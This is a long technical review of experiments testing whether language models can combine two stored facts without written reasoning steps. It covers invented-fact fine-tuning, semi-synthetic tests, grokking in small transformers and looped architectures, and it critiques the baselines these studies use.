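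The labelled Wikipedia corpus would suit a larger version of the OLMo study, but the models that Gottesman and colleagues trained on it are too weak. They have up to 1 billion parameters and correctly answered 7.4% of the single-fact questions in PopQA, a standard test of factual knowledge. If a model knew each fact with that probability, independently, it would know both facts for about one two-hop question in 180. The models correctly answered 66% of the questions whose entities often appear together in the text. This suggests that a model usually learns very little from a single document in which two entities appear together, though one such document is enough to exclude a question from SOCRATES.

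### Questions that nobody would have written

Greenblatt's questions in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* chain together unrelated subjects, which makes a search less necessary. One question asks who won the chemistry Nobel in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. Technetium is element 43, so the year is 1943 and the answer is George de Hevesy. A page that mentions both technetium and de Hevesy would disqualify the question from SOCRATES, but the page would give almost no help in answering it, because chemists are mentioned alongside so many elements.

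In many of these questions the intermediate step is a year, and the 2024 models did badly on questions of that kind in SOCRATES. With filler tokens, Claude Opus 4 got 31% of the two-hop questions right, compared with 60% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini also got 34% of the three-hop questions right, and those are even less likely to have a remembered answer. Guessing from the decade alone can't explain Gemini's two-hop score, so the low year scores on SOCRATES don't show a permanent limit of language models. The two datasets can't be compared exactly, because Greenblatt's questions state the year as a sum and use different facts.

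The choice of facts makes a large difference. When Greenblatt kept only the second hops he thought would be most familiar to models (which element has a given atomic number and which US state joined the Union in a given position), Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%. This version leaves out award winners, so some models' apparent trouble with years may partly be trouble recalling who won a prize in a given year. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 60% to 53%, which Greenblatt tentatively attributes to the model recalling award winners unusually well.

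Even an odd question can end up in training text once someone publishes it. In January 2023 Leo Gao posted a question on the forecasting site Manifold to test whether future models could combine facts without written steps. It asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The sum is 76 + 6 = 82, so the answer is lead. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 80% of the time, but it got only 36% of Greenblatt's newly written similar questions right. Greenblatt suggests that the model was lucky or that the question is easier than most, since the number of faces on a cube is small and familiar. The answer may also have entered Gemini's training text in the years since Gao posted the question. If so, it can't have spread very widely, because Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 got the question wrong on all 128 attempts.

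The same risk applies to SOCRATES for every model trained after its publication. Greenblatt removed his questions from his public code to reduce this risk. When a model's training text is undisclosed, neither a search nor an unusual question can completely rule out a remembered answer. Balesni and colleagues avoid the problem by inventing the facts.

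## Fine-tuning models on invented facts

If experimenters invent a person, a model's pretraining text can't contain anything about that person. They can then fine-tune the model on text they wrote about the person, so they know every sentence it has seen on the subject and don't have to search billions of documents to show that it hasn't seen the answer to a test question. In a two-hop test of this kind, they teach the model r1(e1) = e2 and r2(e2) = e3 in separate texts, leave out the composed fact, r2(r1(e1)) = e3, and then ask for it.

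The design rules out recall of the composed fact. It also rules out a subject-object shortcut, provided the head and answer entities never appear in the same text. The model can still guess from the wording of the question, so the experimenters need to know how often guessing would give the right answer. They also can't exclude a direct link that forms from the single facts during training, like the one Lin, Chen and Xu found in small models.

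### Two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues invented 693 married couples. In one of them, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing, so Russ is the head entity, Hay the bridge and Showing the answer. For 450 couples the fine-tuning text contained both single facts and the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered once with written steps and once without. These couples demonstrated the task. For the other 243 couples the text contained only the single facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. They wrote every question in 30 ways, which makes

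450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580

training items.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, all from 2024. All four models learned the single facts and did well on the test questions when they could write out the steps, but their accuracy was no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. The demonstrations didn't change this. Llama also stayed at chance when the researchers removed either the written-step examples or all the two-hop examples from its training text.

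The single-fact check used the same questions as the training, so a model could have passed it by reciting sentences. To answer with written steps, however, it had to retrieve Hay from a question about a birthplace and then retrieve Showing. It could do both, so it failed without written steps because it couldn't get from one fact to the other within a forward pass.

### Loss on shuffled answers

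Accuracy is a coarse measure, because a model that is slowly learning to combine facts may still rank some wrong city first. Balesni and colleagues therefore also measured the test loss of the two open models, Llama and Qwen. For a one-token answer this is

loss = −ln p(correct answer),

averaged over the questions. If 243 cities are possible and the model spreads its probability evenly, the loss is ln 243, or about 5.5. If it learns just enough to give the right city a probability of 1 in 50, the loss falls to 3.9, although accuracy may still be zero.

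For a chance baseline, the researchers shuffled the correct answers among the test questions and recalculated the average loss. If a model has learned only that the answer is a city and that some cities are more common than others, its probabilities don't depend on who the question is about. The two averages then contain the same terms in a different order, so they are equal. Any gap between them means that the model has linked particular people to particular cities.

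For Llama and Qwen, the two losses were nearly identical throughout training. This is stronger evidence of failure than the accuracy alone, since it makes it unlikely that the models had a weak ability that the scoring missed. Bad formatting can't explain the failure either, because the researchers restricted the open models to valid answers.

### Ordering the layers and supervising the bridge

Fine-tuning might have stored Hay's birthplace in too early a layer for the model to use it after identifying Hay. That can't be the whole explanation, because about half the couples should have their facts stored in the right order by chance, which would put accuracy near 50%.

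Balesni and colleagues tested the idea anyway by controlling which layers were trained on each set of facts. They trained Llama on the marriages, updating only layers 0 to 12, then on the birthplaces, updating only layers 12 to 24, and then on the two-hop questions, updating every layer. They ran the sequence twice to reduce forgetting. The test loss fell slightly but stayed close to the shuffled baseline. Training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts and at answering with written steps, so some of its failures may have come from poor recall of the facts.

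They also tried to make the model find the bridge. The usual training loss depends only on the final answer, whether the model infers it or memorizes it. The researchers added a term to it:

L = L_LM + c · L_aux

L_LM is the usual loss, and L_aux is low when the hidden state after layer 10, at the last token of the bridge's description, resembles "Hay". One version measured this resemblance by how strongly the model's output layer predicted "Hay" when applied to that hidden state. Another measured how closely the hidden state's direction matched that of the input embedding of "Hay".

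L_aux fell to zero on the training questions but stayed near chance on the test questions, and accuracy didn't improve. The model had evidently memorized which bridge went with which training question, so the bridge never became reliably available on the test questions. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model would have used it. Balesni and colleagues also point out that L_aux rewards the presence of the bridge but not its use in a second lookup. A loss that rewarded its use would need second-order gradients, which are hard to compute when training runs across several processors.

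### Facts that share a document

Llama did better when both facts about a couple appeared in the same fine-tuning document, with the marriage before the birthplace, and answered some test questions correctly without written steps. Balesni and colleagues count this as latent two-hop reasoning, but they also give a reason to doubt it. When Russ and Showing, the birthplace of Russ's spouse, appear in one document, training makes Russ directly predictive of Showing. Putting the facts in separate documents was meant to prevent this subject-object shortcut.

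Their appendix describes variations that might separate the two explanations. Inserting details about the couple's height and love of climbing between the two facts made little difference, as either explanation would predict. A more useful variation listed the marriages of several couples in each document, followed by the birthplaces. A model that had learned only which names appeared in the same document would then have several cities to choose from.

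| Couples in the document | Accuracy | Test loss | Right answers from a random choice among the document's cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Above chance | Below the shuffled baseline | 25% |
| 11 | At chance | Below the shuffled baseline | 9% |

Balesni and colleagues take the low loss when 11 couples share a document as a sign that the model still learned some two-hop reasoning. Their baseline can't establish this because they shuffled the answers across the whole test set. A model that linked Russ equally to all 11 cities in his document would have a loss of ln 11, or about 2.4, without combining any facts. That is far below the loss of 5.5 from guessing at random among 243 cities. A fairer baseline would shuffle answers only among couples who shared a document.

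The version with four couples gave an accuracy of only about 5%, averaged over three random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples). A reader who reran this version with another seed got about 25%, and took this as a sign that two circuits compete during training, one that memorizes facts and one that combines them, and that which one grows depends on chance. That may be so, but a model that remembered the document perfectly and picked one of the four cities at random would also score 25%.

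Counting the wrong answers would be more informative. If the model inferred the birthplace, it should answer Showing much more often than any other city in Russ's document. For this test to work, the other couples would have to be the same in every wording of the document. If they varied, Russ would appear with Showing 30 times and with each of the other cities only a few times, so a simple association would favour the right answer. Results also differ so much between seeds that an average over three runs is a poor guide to the next run's result.

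In a separate test, the researchers put the facts into the prompt and did no fine-tuning. The prompt contained the two facts about the target couple and the facts about 10 other couples, in random order, and the model answered some of the questions without writing out steps. A direct link is an implausible explanation here because the model had never seen the names paired before. Detkov and colleagues' control condition, in which every model composed all the chains in its prompt, removes most of the remaining doubt. But a model with both facts in its prompt doesn't need to retrieve anything from its parameters, which was the difficult part of the test with separate documents.

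### One invented fact and one real one

The semi-synthetic test comes from Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*. They invented one of the two facts and relied on pretraining for the other. They gave 20 made-up people such names as Grace Miller and Ethan Parker and paired them at random with 20 real cities. The invented fact could take either position:

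- As the first hop, the model learned that a person lives in Tokyo, and had to say what language people speak in that person's city.
- As the second hop, it learned that a person is the mayor of Tokyo, and had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple.

Feng and colleagues ranked the 20 possible answers by the probability the model gave each one. A rank of 0 means the right answer came first, and random order would produce an average rank of 9.5. They fine-tuned OLMo 7B, which has 32 layers, and repeated the training with some layers frozen at their pretrained values.

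| Frozen layers | Average rank of the right language | Average rank of the right mayor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model could use an invented fact in both positions, though less reliably as a second hop. The layers that stored the fact determined the position in which the model could use it. With the first 24 layers frozen, the model still recited perfectly where each person lived but did badly on the language questions. Freezing the last 8 layers hurt its answers to the mayor questions instead. We would expect this pattern if the model looks up the first fact in lower layers and the second in higher ones, whereas a direct link between name and answer would not obviously explain it. All three fine-tuned versions passed the single-fact check.

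Balesni and colleagues adopted the design because they thought results for one kind of bridge, cities, should be treated with caution. They made 17 datasets, each with about 20 facts that link invented people to real things of one kind. In the dataset on programming languages, for example, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite is Scala. They trained Llama 3 8B on one dataset at a time, with three seeds for each, and asked 63 kinds of two-hop question, such as who created Nadia's favourite language or when it came out.

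The model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without written steps it got about 20% of the two-hop questions right, and its loss was well below that for shuffled answers. If it had combined the facts perfectly whenever it knew both, it would have scored about

0.99 × 0.65 ≈ 64%.

The model therefore reached about 31% of the maximum possible score. Multiplying the averages is safe here because the model knew almost all the invented facts, so the maximum depends almost entirely on its score on the real facts. Accounting for lucky guesses would lower the estimate. If the model guessed right 5% of the time whenever it failed to combine the facts, it would have combined them in about 25% of the cases where it knew both.

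Some of the shortfall may come from the real facts. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes active facts, from which a model can generalize, from inert facts, which it can only recall. Models generalized better from facts that a simple linear function could easily read from them before fine-tuning, and this measure predicted generalization better than recall did. The paper studies inferences that hold only statistically, not two-hop questions, but some of the real facts in the semi-synthetic test, such as who created Scala, may also be inert.

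### Hints in the invented names

An example from Balesni and colleagues casts doubt on their view that shortcuts cannot produce above-chance scores in the semi-synthetic test. To illustrate the design, they give Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's country of birth as Finland, and Virtanen is one of the most common Finnish surnames. A model that had never been fine-tuned could guess Finland from her name and then name the capital of her country of birth.

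The shuffled baseline doesn't control for hints in the invented names. It does control for what the model gains from knowing what kind of answer to expect and which answers are common, because the shuffled answers are the same ones. But shuffling also breaks the connection between Virtanen and Helsinki, so a hint in the name would make the correct answers look better than the shuffled ones, just as inference would. Asking the model the same questions before fine-tuning would detect such a hint. The paper's appendix doesn't list the invented names or report such a test.

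Hints in the names are unlikely to explain the whole result. The name Hassan-Virtanen doesn't suggest Scala or its creator, Martin Odersky, so the risk is mostly limited to bridges such as countries, cities and spoken languages. But accuracy varied a great deal with the kind of bridge and answer, which makes it harder to say how much of the 20% would remain without these cases.

Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the cities at random. The last row of their table also reports the test that the other paper lacks. Before fine-tuning, the right language had an average rank of 9.25, barely different from the 9.5 expected from random order, so the model could infer almost nothing about the language from the names alone.

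The appendix by Balesni and colleagues describes prompts with 20 solved examples drawn from the training data, but it is unclear whether the semi-synthetic experiments used them. The heading covers all four experiments, although some of the wording fits only the invented couples. A semi-synthetic dataset has only about 20 facts, so if these prompts were used there, they would have contained most of the invented facts, and the model would have had to retrieve only the real one. Feng and colleagues gave the model only the unfinished sentence.

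### A direct link formed in training

Lin, Chen and Xu's additive model is a more serious challenge because it needs neither hints nor shared documents. When a language model learns that Nadia's favourite language is Scala, her name may take on some of Scala's associations, including Odersky. The language model could then complete "the creator is" from her name alone, without first retrieving her favourite language. Each semi-synthetic dataset teaches only one relation about its people, and the additive model did best under that condition.

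The account also fits the contrast between the two kinds of test. Scala recurs throughout the documents that discuss it, so pretraining may supply the equivalent of Lin and colleagues' trivial items (e2 → e2) for Scala, but not for a fictional spouse called Hay. A direct link would then form through a real bridge but not an invented one. This is only a conjecture, because "Hay" is also an ordinary English word that the model has often seen repeated.

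An experimenter could test for an additive link by teaching the model two facts about Nadia, say a favourite language and a favourite film, and asking for the creator of one and the director of the other. An additive link would mix up the associations of the two, whereas a model that looks up the bridge entity should keep them apart. The experimenter could also ask who "the creator" is in connection with Nadia, without mentioning a language. If the right answer is just as probable as when the question mentions the language, the model isn't using the first relation.

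Feng and colleagues have some evidence against a purely direct link. Besides reporting the layer results, they taught OLMo an invented rule that connects people to animals through cities. Each city had its own animal, such as a tiger for Tokyo. The model learned 80 facts of the form "John Doe dax Tokyo" and then their consequences, such as "John Doe wug the tiger", where "dax" and "wug" are made-up verbs.

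The researchers subtracted the model's parameters after the facts from its parameters after the consequences. If the second stage of training had taught the model a step from city to animal, the difference should contain that step. They then added the difference to a copy of the model that had learned the same names with different cities:

W_graft = W_F′ + (W_F,Impl − W_F)

W_F are the parameters after training on the original facts, W_F,Impl are the parameters after training on the consequences as well, and W_F′ are those of the copy with the reassigned cities. If John Doe was reassigned to Paris, the grafted model should associate him with the animal of Paris, even though no training text had connected that animal to him.

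The average rank of these new answers improved from 9.13 to 1.13. In a control, the researchers transferred the change from a model that had trained on the consequences without the facts, and the average rank was 8.38. The change transferred in the main experiment must therefore have included a step that works for whatever city the model has stored. It also included some memorized pairs of names and animals, since the original answers, now wrong, had an average rank of 3.30, much better than chance.

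### Why two invented facts fail to combine

Balesni and colleagues attribute the failure to the bridge entity's two roles. "Russ is married to Hay" trains the model to output "Hay", while "Hay was born in Showing" trains it to respond to "Hay" as an input. Training doesn't require the hidden state that produces "Hay" to resemble the one that arises when the model reads it. In a two-hop question, the internal result of the first lookup has to start the second, but that result may have the wrong form. Writing "Hay" down avoids the problem because the model then reads the name as an input.

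As the researchers acknowledge, this doesn't by itself explain why the semi-synthetic test succeeded, because "Nadia's favourite language is Scala" also teaches the bridge only as an output. A possible explanation is that in pretraining the model both predicted the word "Scala" and processed it as input in thousands of contexts, and may have developed a representation that serves both purposes. Hay appears only in one fact about a marriage and one about a birthplace. If this explanation is right, whether the bridge is invented matters more than which of the facts is invented.

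*Dynamic Weight Grafting* makes the account more plausible by identifying two routes by which a model retrieves a fact learned in fine-tuning. The model can add the information while it processes the entity's name, or recall it at the last token, just before answering. Sometimes either route is enough, and sometimes the model needs both. A model that retrieves Russ's spouse only at the last token will answer the single-fact question perfectly, but by the time it finds Hay, few layers may remain for a second lookup.

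Another possible explanation is that two-hop questions require facts to be stored twice. A transformer, the type of network used in all these studies, can't go back to a lower layer, so it may need one copy of a fact for the first hop and another for the second. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, measured how much information small transformers held after training from scratch on two-hop questions, and the amounts were consistent with learning every fact twice. When the transformers wrote out the intermediate steps, learning each fact once seemed to be enough. The birthplaces of the 243 test couples appeared only in single-fact questions, so Llama may never have stored the copy it needed for two-hop questions.

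Feng and colleagues' results on mayors don't fit a strict version of this, because the model used an invented fact as a second hop without having practised it in that position. Fine-tuning on single facts can evidently store some of them in several layers at once, but the average rank of 1.80 suggests that it doesn't do so reliably.

The experiment with animals suggests that two-hop inference also depends on the order of training. After learning the rule from the consequences of facts about 80 people, OLMo could apply it to 20 new people for whom it had learned only the city. It did well if the facts came before their consequences or were mixed with them, and much worse if the consequences came first, even though it learned all the training sentences in each case. Feng and colleagues' explanation is that if the model has already learned that John Doe goes with Tokyo, it can reduce its loss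 on the consequence by learning to get from Tokyo to the tiger. Otherwise it can only memorize that John Doe goes with the tiger. The model trained on the consequences first still generalized a little, which they can't explain.

In that experiment the new people came from the same 20 cities, so every bridge had served as a bridge in training. In the test by Balesni and colleagues, each spouse belonged to a single couple, so none of the 243 test bridges had been a bridge in training. Llama could learn from the 450 demonstrations what a two-hop answer looks like, but not how to get from Hay to Showing. This would also explain why the order of the layers made so little difference.

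### How much a failure proves

Llama 3 8B never succeeded at latent two-hop inference when both facts were invented, but it succeeded about a fifth of the time when only one was. An experimenter who ran only the first test could have wrongly concluded that the model can't make such inferences at all.

When the loss is clearly below the baseline, luck doesn't explain the success, and the design leaves few other explanations. A failure is harder to interpret because it has many possible causes besides inability. One possible cause is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. Feng and colleagues found that OLMo learned the single facts about equally well at two learning rates but did much worse on the two-hop questions at the higher one, 0.00001. Balesni and colleagues used that same rate for Llama in the test with two invented facts, and one 13 times lower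 in the semi-synthetic test. They report that in preliminary experiments the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases did not explain the difference between the tests. The failure is therefore unlikely to be due simply to training settings, although nobody can try every combination.

The amount of data may be another cause. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues found that small models trained from scratch could learn to answer without written steps, but that the data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops. The 450 demonstrations may therefore have been too few. For GPT-4o, the fine-tuning service may also be a cause. GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o mini even with written steps, and Balesni and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's service is less effective at teaching new knowledge to the larger model.

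Passing a test with invented facts is stronger evidence than failing one, as some made-up probabilities show. Suppose a model capable of latent inference passes half the time, because the set-up is so unlike pretraining, and an incapable model passes 2% of the time. A pass then favours capability by 50 to 2, or 25 to 1, while a fail favours incapability by only 98 to 50, or about 2 to 1.

The advantage depends on keeping false passes rare. If hints in names or direct links let an incapable model pass 20% of the time, a capable model would be only 2.5 times as likely to pass. Feng and colleagues used random names and ran a check before fine-tuning, so their result is the more secure of the two positive ones, although it covers only cities. Balesni and colleagues' result covers many more kinds of fact, but its average of 20% comes from one 8-billion-parameter model. It doesn't show how often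 larger models combine facts, or how often they do so when all the facts come from pretraining.

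## Training small models with some compositions held out

Balesni and colleagues knew everything they had taught Llama about Russ and Hay, but not how the model had learned to combine facts in pretraining, or which facts it had practised on. Researchers can remove that uncertainty by training a small model from random parameters on text they generated themselves. Because they have every training sequence, they can be certain that a composed fact was missing. They also know which single facts served as steps in composed facts, and in which position. This would be very hard to establish for a model trained on web text.

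### Four kinds of test question

Suppose a model trains on these four single facts, among many others:

- Ada's boss is Ben.
- Eli's boss is Ben.
- Ben's friend is Cleo.
- Ben's sister is Fay.

The model also trains on some composed facts. "Ada's boss's doctor is Dan" uses the fact about Ada's boss, and "Gus's boss's friend is Cleo" uses the fact about Ben's friend. No composed fact in the training text uses the fact about Eli's boss or the one about Ben's sister. Researchers call a fact in-distribution (I) if a composed fact in the training text uses it, and out-of-distribution (O) if the model saw it only on its own. They label each test question with two letters, one for each hop in order.

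| Split | Question | Answer | First-hop fact | Second-hop fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | Ada's boss's friend | Cleo | Used in compositions | Used in compositions |
| OI | Eli's boss's friend | Cleo | Seen only alone | Used in compositions |
| IO | Ada's boss's sister | Fay | Used in compositions | Seen only alone |
| OO | Eli's boss's sister | Fay | Seen only alone | Seen only alone |

The training text contains none of these four composed facts, so the model can't answer correctly by recalling the composed fact, even in the II split.

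Most of the experiments below use a design from Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They created 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 relations, out of a possible 200, to other entities chosen at random. This makes 40,000 single facts, of which they marked 5% as O. Every entity and relation is a single made-up token, so a two-hop question has three tokens: the head entity, the first relation and the second relation. The training text contained all the single facts and, in a typical run, 7.2 composed facts for every I fact:

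0.95 × 40,000 × 7.2 = 273,600.

That is about 38% of the composed facts that can be built from I facts alone. The II questions come from the remainder.

Shortcuts would rarely give the right answer here because the facts are random. About 200 facts share each relation, so a guess from the second relation alone would be right about 0.5% of the time. A subject-object shortcut would also rarely work. Each head entity appears in about 137 trained compositions, and the answer to a new question would be among those 137 answers by chance only about 7% of the time.

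### Memorization first, inference much later

Wang and colleagues trained an 8-layer GPT-2-type model. After about 14,000 training steps it answered more than 99% of the trained items correctly, but until then it had never scored above 9.2% on II questions. With about 50 times as much training, its accuracy on II questions rose to almost 100%. Such delayed success, long after a model has fitted its training data, is called grokking. On OO questions the model showed no success even after 2 million steps.

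The model answered the trained two-hop questions correctly throughout, but the way it answered them changed. At the start of grokking, the hidden state that carried the bridge had very little effect on the answer, which suggests that the model was mostly recalling composed facts. By the end the effect was strong, so the same correct answer could come from recall at one point in training and from inference at another.

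Wang and colleagues explain the change by counting what each method has to store. A model that recalls answers must store all the single facts and all the trained compositions, a total of 313,600 items. A model that infers them needs one copy of the single facts for the first hop and at most one more for the second, so it stores at most 80,000 items. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, which in the long run favours the method that stores less.

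If this is right, a larger number of composed facts per single fact should make grokking faster, because recalling the answers then takes more storage, while inferring them takes hardly any more. The results matched this prediction. With 18 composed facts per single fact, the model reached 96.7% on II questions before it had finished fitting the training data, although at that ratio the training data included about 95% of all possible compositions. Adding entities at a fixed ratio made no difference. Stronger weight decay sped up grokking, as the explanation also predicts.

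The same account explains the failure on OO questions. The model looks up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers, but training doesn't push it to store a fact in the upper layers unless that fact has served as a second hop. Wang and colleagues compared this with a task where the model judges which of two entities is, say, older. There the model can look up both facts side by side in the lower layers, so it needs only one copy of each, and after grokking it also succeeded with facts it had seen only on their own. The two-hop failure therefore seems to come from where the model stores the facts rather than from a general inability to use facts it has seen only on their own.

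### Which hop needs the practice

An OO question changes both hops at once. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) added the OI and IO splits to change one hop at a time. Their model memorized the training data, then learned to answer II questions, and later OI questions. It never learned to answer questions whose second-hop fact was O.

In a more precise test, the researchers removed certain facts from the second position in all training compositions but kept them in the first. The model then failed the II questions that needed those facts as second hops, while its other answers were unaffected. It could use a fact as a second hop only if the fact had appeared in that position during training, and appearing as a first hop didn't help. Facts that appeared more often as second hops also became usable there earlier in training.

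The difference comes from the order of the tokens. The question "Eli, boss, friend" begins with the same two tokens as the single fact "Eli, boss, Ben". A transformer of this type computes the hidden state at "boss" only from the tokens up to that point, so the state is identical in both cases. Learning the single fact therefore trains the first hop directly. Single facts don't train the second hop directly, because a single fact about Ben includes his name in the input, while in a two-hop question the model has to supply it.

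Being able to read the bridge from this hidden state is weak evidence of inference in these models, because the state must contain the bridge anyway for the model to complete the single fact. During the memorization phase, Ye and colleagues could already read the bridge in 92% of cases for I facts, although the model couldn't yet answer new two-hop questions.

The advantage of the first hop depends on wording that puts the head entity first. In "the spouse of the performer of Imagine", the second relation comes first, and the hidden states no longer match those for "the performer of Imagine". Success on OI questions in these experiments may therefore not carry over to questions with this word order.

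Ye and colleagues go further and call the OI success "illusory". They think the model hasn't learned a general first step and only benefits from the way training on I facts shapes its hidden states. In support of this, they found that the OI success disappeared when they removed the separate I facts from training, and that it appeared when 80% of the facts were I but not at 50% or 30%.

However, these results concern how the ability arises and how far it extends, not whether the model uses the bridge. Another of their experiments suggests that it does. They copied the middle-layer hidden state at the first relation from one question into another, and counted a success only if the model then gave the answer that the receiving question's relation yields for the transplanted bridge. This almost never worked during memorization but was effective once the model had learned to generalize, averaged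 over bridges from I and O facts. An OI answer produced by using the bridge is latent inference, whatever made it possible.

Models do not succeed on OI questions in every study. Johnston and colleagues removed seven components, one at a time, from the two-hop training questions of their small transformers, but kept every single fact. Without written steps, the models succeeded only when the missing component was a complete question, which corresponds to II. They failed when it was a pair of first entity and first relation, although these questions also put the head entity first. Their models were much smaller, with 250,000 to 15 million parameters, and may have had no spare capacity. The share of I facts may also have mattered, as it did for Ye and colleagues.

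Ye and colleagues also complicate the single-fact check by showing that a model can combine facts that never appeared on their own in its training text. A model trained only on composed facts still learned to answer II questions, though it took much longer. When the researchers left out only some of the single facts, the model could state the missing ones, presumably having worked them out from the compositions.

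### Inside the second hop

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* looks for the cause of the failure inside a similar 8-layer model trained for 3.5 million steps on the same kind of data. The model reached 100% on II questions and more than 80% on OI, but stayed near zero on IO and OO.

The researchers first tested whether the model represents a bridge the same way regardless of which fact leads to it. They took a trained question in which, for example, Ada leads to the bridge Ben. They replaced the layer-5 hidden state at the first relation with one from a different single fact that also leads to Ben, such as the fact about Gus's boss. If the two states are interchangeable, the answer should stay the same. During memorization, it usually changed. Swapping in states from I facts began to leave the answer unchanged at about the time the model learned to answer II questions. States from O facts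 began to do so later, as accuracy on OI questions rose.

An unchanged answer could also mean that the model ignores the replaced state. The researchers tested this by replacing the state with random noise, which lowered accuracy. They also replaced the state at the second relation with one from a question with a different answer, in case the original answer was already stored there. With these controls, the swap is good evidence that the model uses a shared representation of Ben, and that questions become answerable as their first hops start to produce it.

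This explains the success on II and OI questions. For the failures, the researchers examined what the upper layers do with a single fact. They tried to predict the final hidden state at the relation from the layer-5 state at the same token, using a linear map:

h(final layer) ≈ W · h(layer 5).

For single facts, the linear prediction was nearly perfect. The model had already found the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only converted it into output. The fit was much worse at the second relation of a two-hop question, and the researchers conclude that the upper layers must perform non-linear computation there. The test can't quite show that, because at layer 5 the bridge is still at the first relation, one token earlier. No function, linear or not, could predict the answer well from the state at the second relation alone.

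Blocking attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, gives more direct evidence. When the researchers blocked attention from the relation back to the entity in layers 6 to 8, the model still answered most single-fact questions. But accuracy on two-hop questions fell to nearly zero when they blocked attention from the second relation back to the first in the same layers. So the upper layers perform a lookup in two-hop questions, and training on single facts doesn't teach them to do it.

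### Three ways to repair the failure

If the upper layers lack only the O facts, teaching those layers the facts should improve accuracy. The researchers tested this by feeding layer 6 hidden states representing the entity and relation in an O fact, and training layers 6 to 8 to produce the answer. They showed the model no new compositions. Accuracy on IO and OO questions rose substantially, which is the strongest support for their explanation.

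Their other remedy is a looped model, in which the top four layers have the same parameters as the bottom four, so the input in effect passes through one set of layers twice. A fact stored once is then available for both hops. The table gives the accuracy the paper reports for looped models trained on symbolic facts and on English sentences drawn from Wikidata.

| Looped model and data | II | OI | IO | OO |
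|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT type, symbolic facts | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama type, symbolic facts | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT type, English sentences | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama type, English sentences | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

An appendix to the paper gives lower scores for a looped GPT model, about 80% on OI and 60% on OO. Looped models with more layers did better, so the two sets of scores may come from models of different depths. Both sets are far above the standard model's near-zero scores on IO and OO.

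Results from the looped model also support the idea, from the fine-tuning experiments, that a bridge has different forms as an output and as an input. The researchers compared the hidden state representing the bridge at layer 5 with the state at layer 1 when the model reads the bridge's name. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction, was about 0 in the standard model, meaning the states were unrelated, and 0.81 in the looped model.

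A standard architecture can also succeed if the training text changes. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, repeated each single fact with a meaningless placeholder in front of it, so that "Ben, sister, Fay" also appeared as "placeholder, Ben, sister, Fay". The added items contain no composed facts, but they move "sister" to the third position, where a two-hop question has its second relation. They also put "Ben" in the second position, where a two-hop question would have "boss" and the model would have to work out that the boss is Ben.

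On a small set of facts, with 200 entities and 20 relations, their 8-layer model eventually answered all the OO questions correctly, compared with almost none when it trained on the original text. They then left out parts of the training text to see which mattered:

- When only the O facts had the placeholder format, the model failed on OO questions.
- When all the I facts but only some of the O facts had it, the model answered only some of the OO questions.
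- When the training text contained no composed facts, the model failed on II questions as well.

Venuto and Venuto suggest that the I facts connect the new format to the compositions, so the model comes to process a named Ben and an inferred Ben in the same way. It can then do the same for O facts it has seen in the new format. With the full 2,000 entities, OO accuracy rose more slowly and hadn't reached 100% when training ended. Presenting only some of the O facts in the new format also no longer helped. They expect longer training would close the gap, but lacked the computing power to check.

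They also tried the trivial items that Lin and colleagues used to create direct links from head to answer. Without composed facts in the training text, accuracy stayed at zero on both II and OO questions. Lin and colleagues' models had done worse with nine first relations than with one, and this experiment used 20 relations that could occur at either hop. Such direct links therefore probably don't explain the successes with these larger sets of random facts.

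### A test in English that may measure recall

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* studies the question in English instead of made-up tokens. The researchers invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a city of work, and gave each a friend and an enemy. They split the people into two halves so that everyone's friend and enemy came from their own half. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model from scratch on everyone's biography and, in most versions, on composed facts about the people in only one half, called the exposed half here. They then fine-tuned it on questions about three-quarters of the exposed half and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the unexposed half.

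With biographies alone, the model got 97% of single facts right and about 1% of two-hop questions. Adding composed facts to the pretraining text gave these two-hop scores:

| Composed facts in the pretraining text | Exposed people | Unexposed people |
|---|---|---|
| English, with the friend or enemy named | 2% | 2% |
| English, without the name | 54% | 1% |
| Structured records, without the name | 71% | 1% |
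| English and records, with and without the name | 76% | 1% |

The result for unexposed people is sound. None of the facts about them had been used in a composition, so these are OO questions, and the failure matches the one in the symbolic experiments. The model failed even when it could recall both single facts, so missing facts don't explain the failure.

The 76% is harder to interpret, because the exposed test people were held out only from the fine-tuning, not the pretraining. The paper describes composed facts about the whole exposed half, and its sample sentences state the answers, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford." It doesn't mention keeping any of these facts out of the pretraining text for the test. If the text included Halloway's, a question about his friend's birth city tests whether the model can recall a sentence it has seen, just as the single-fact questions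 do. In that case, the score doesn't measure success on II questions, and some or all of it may be recall.

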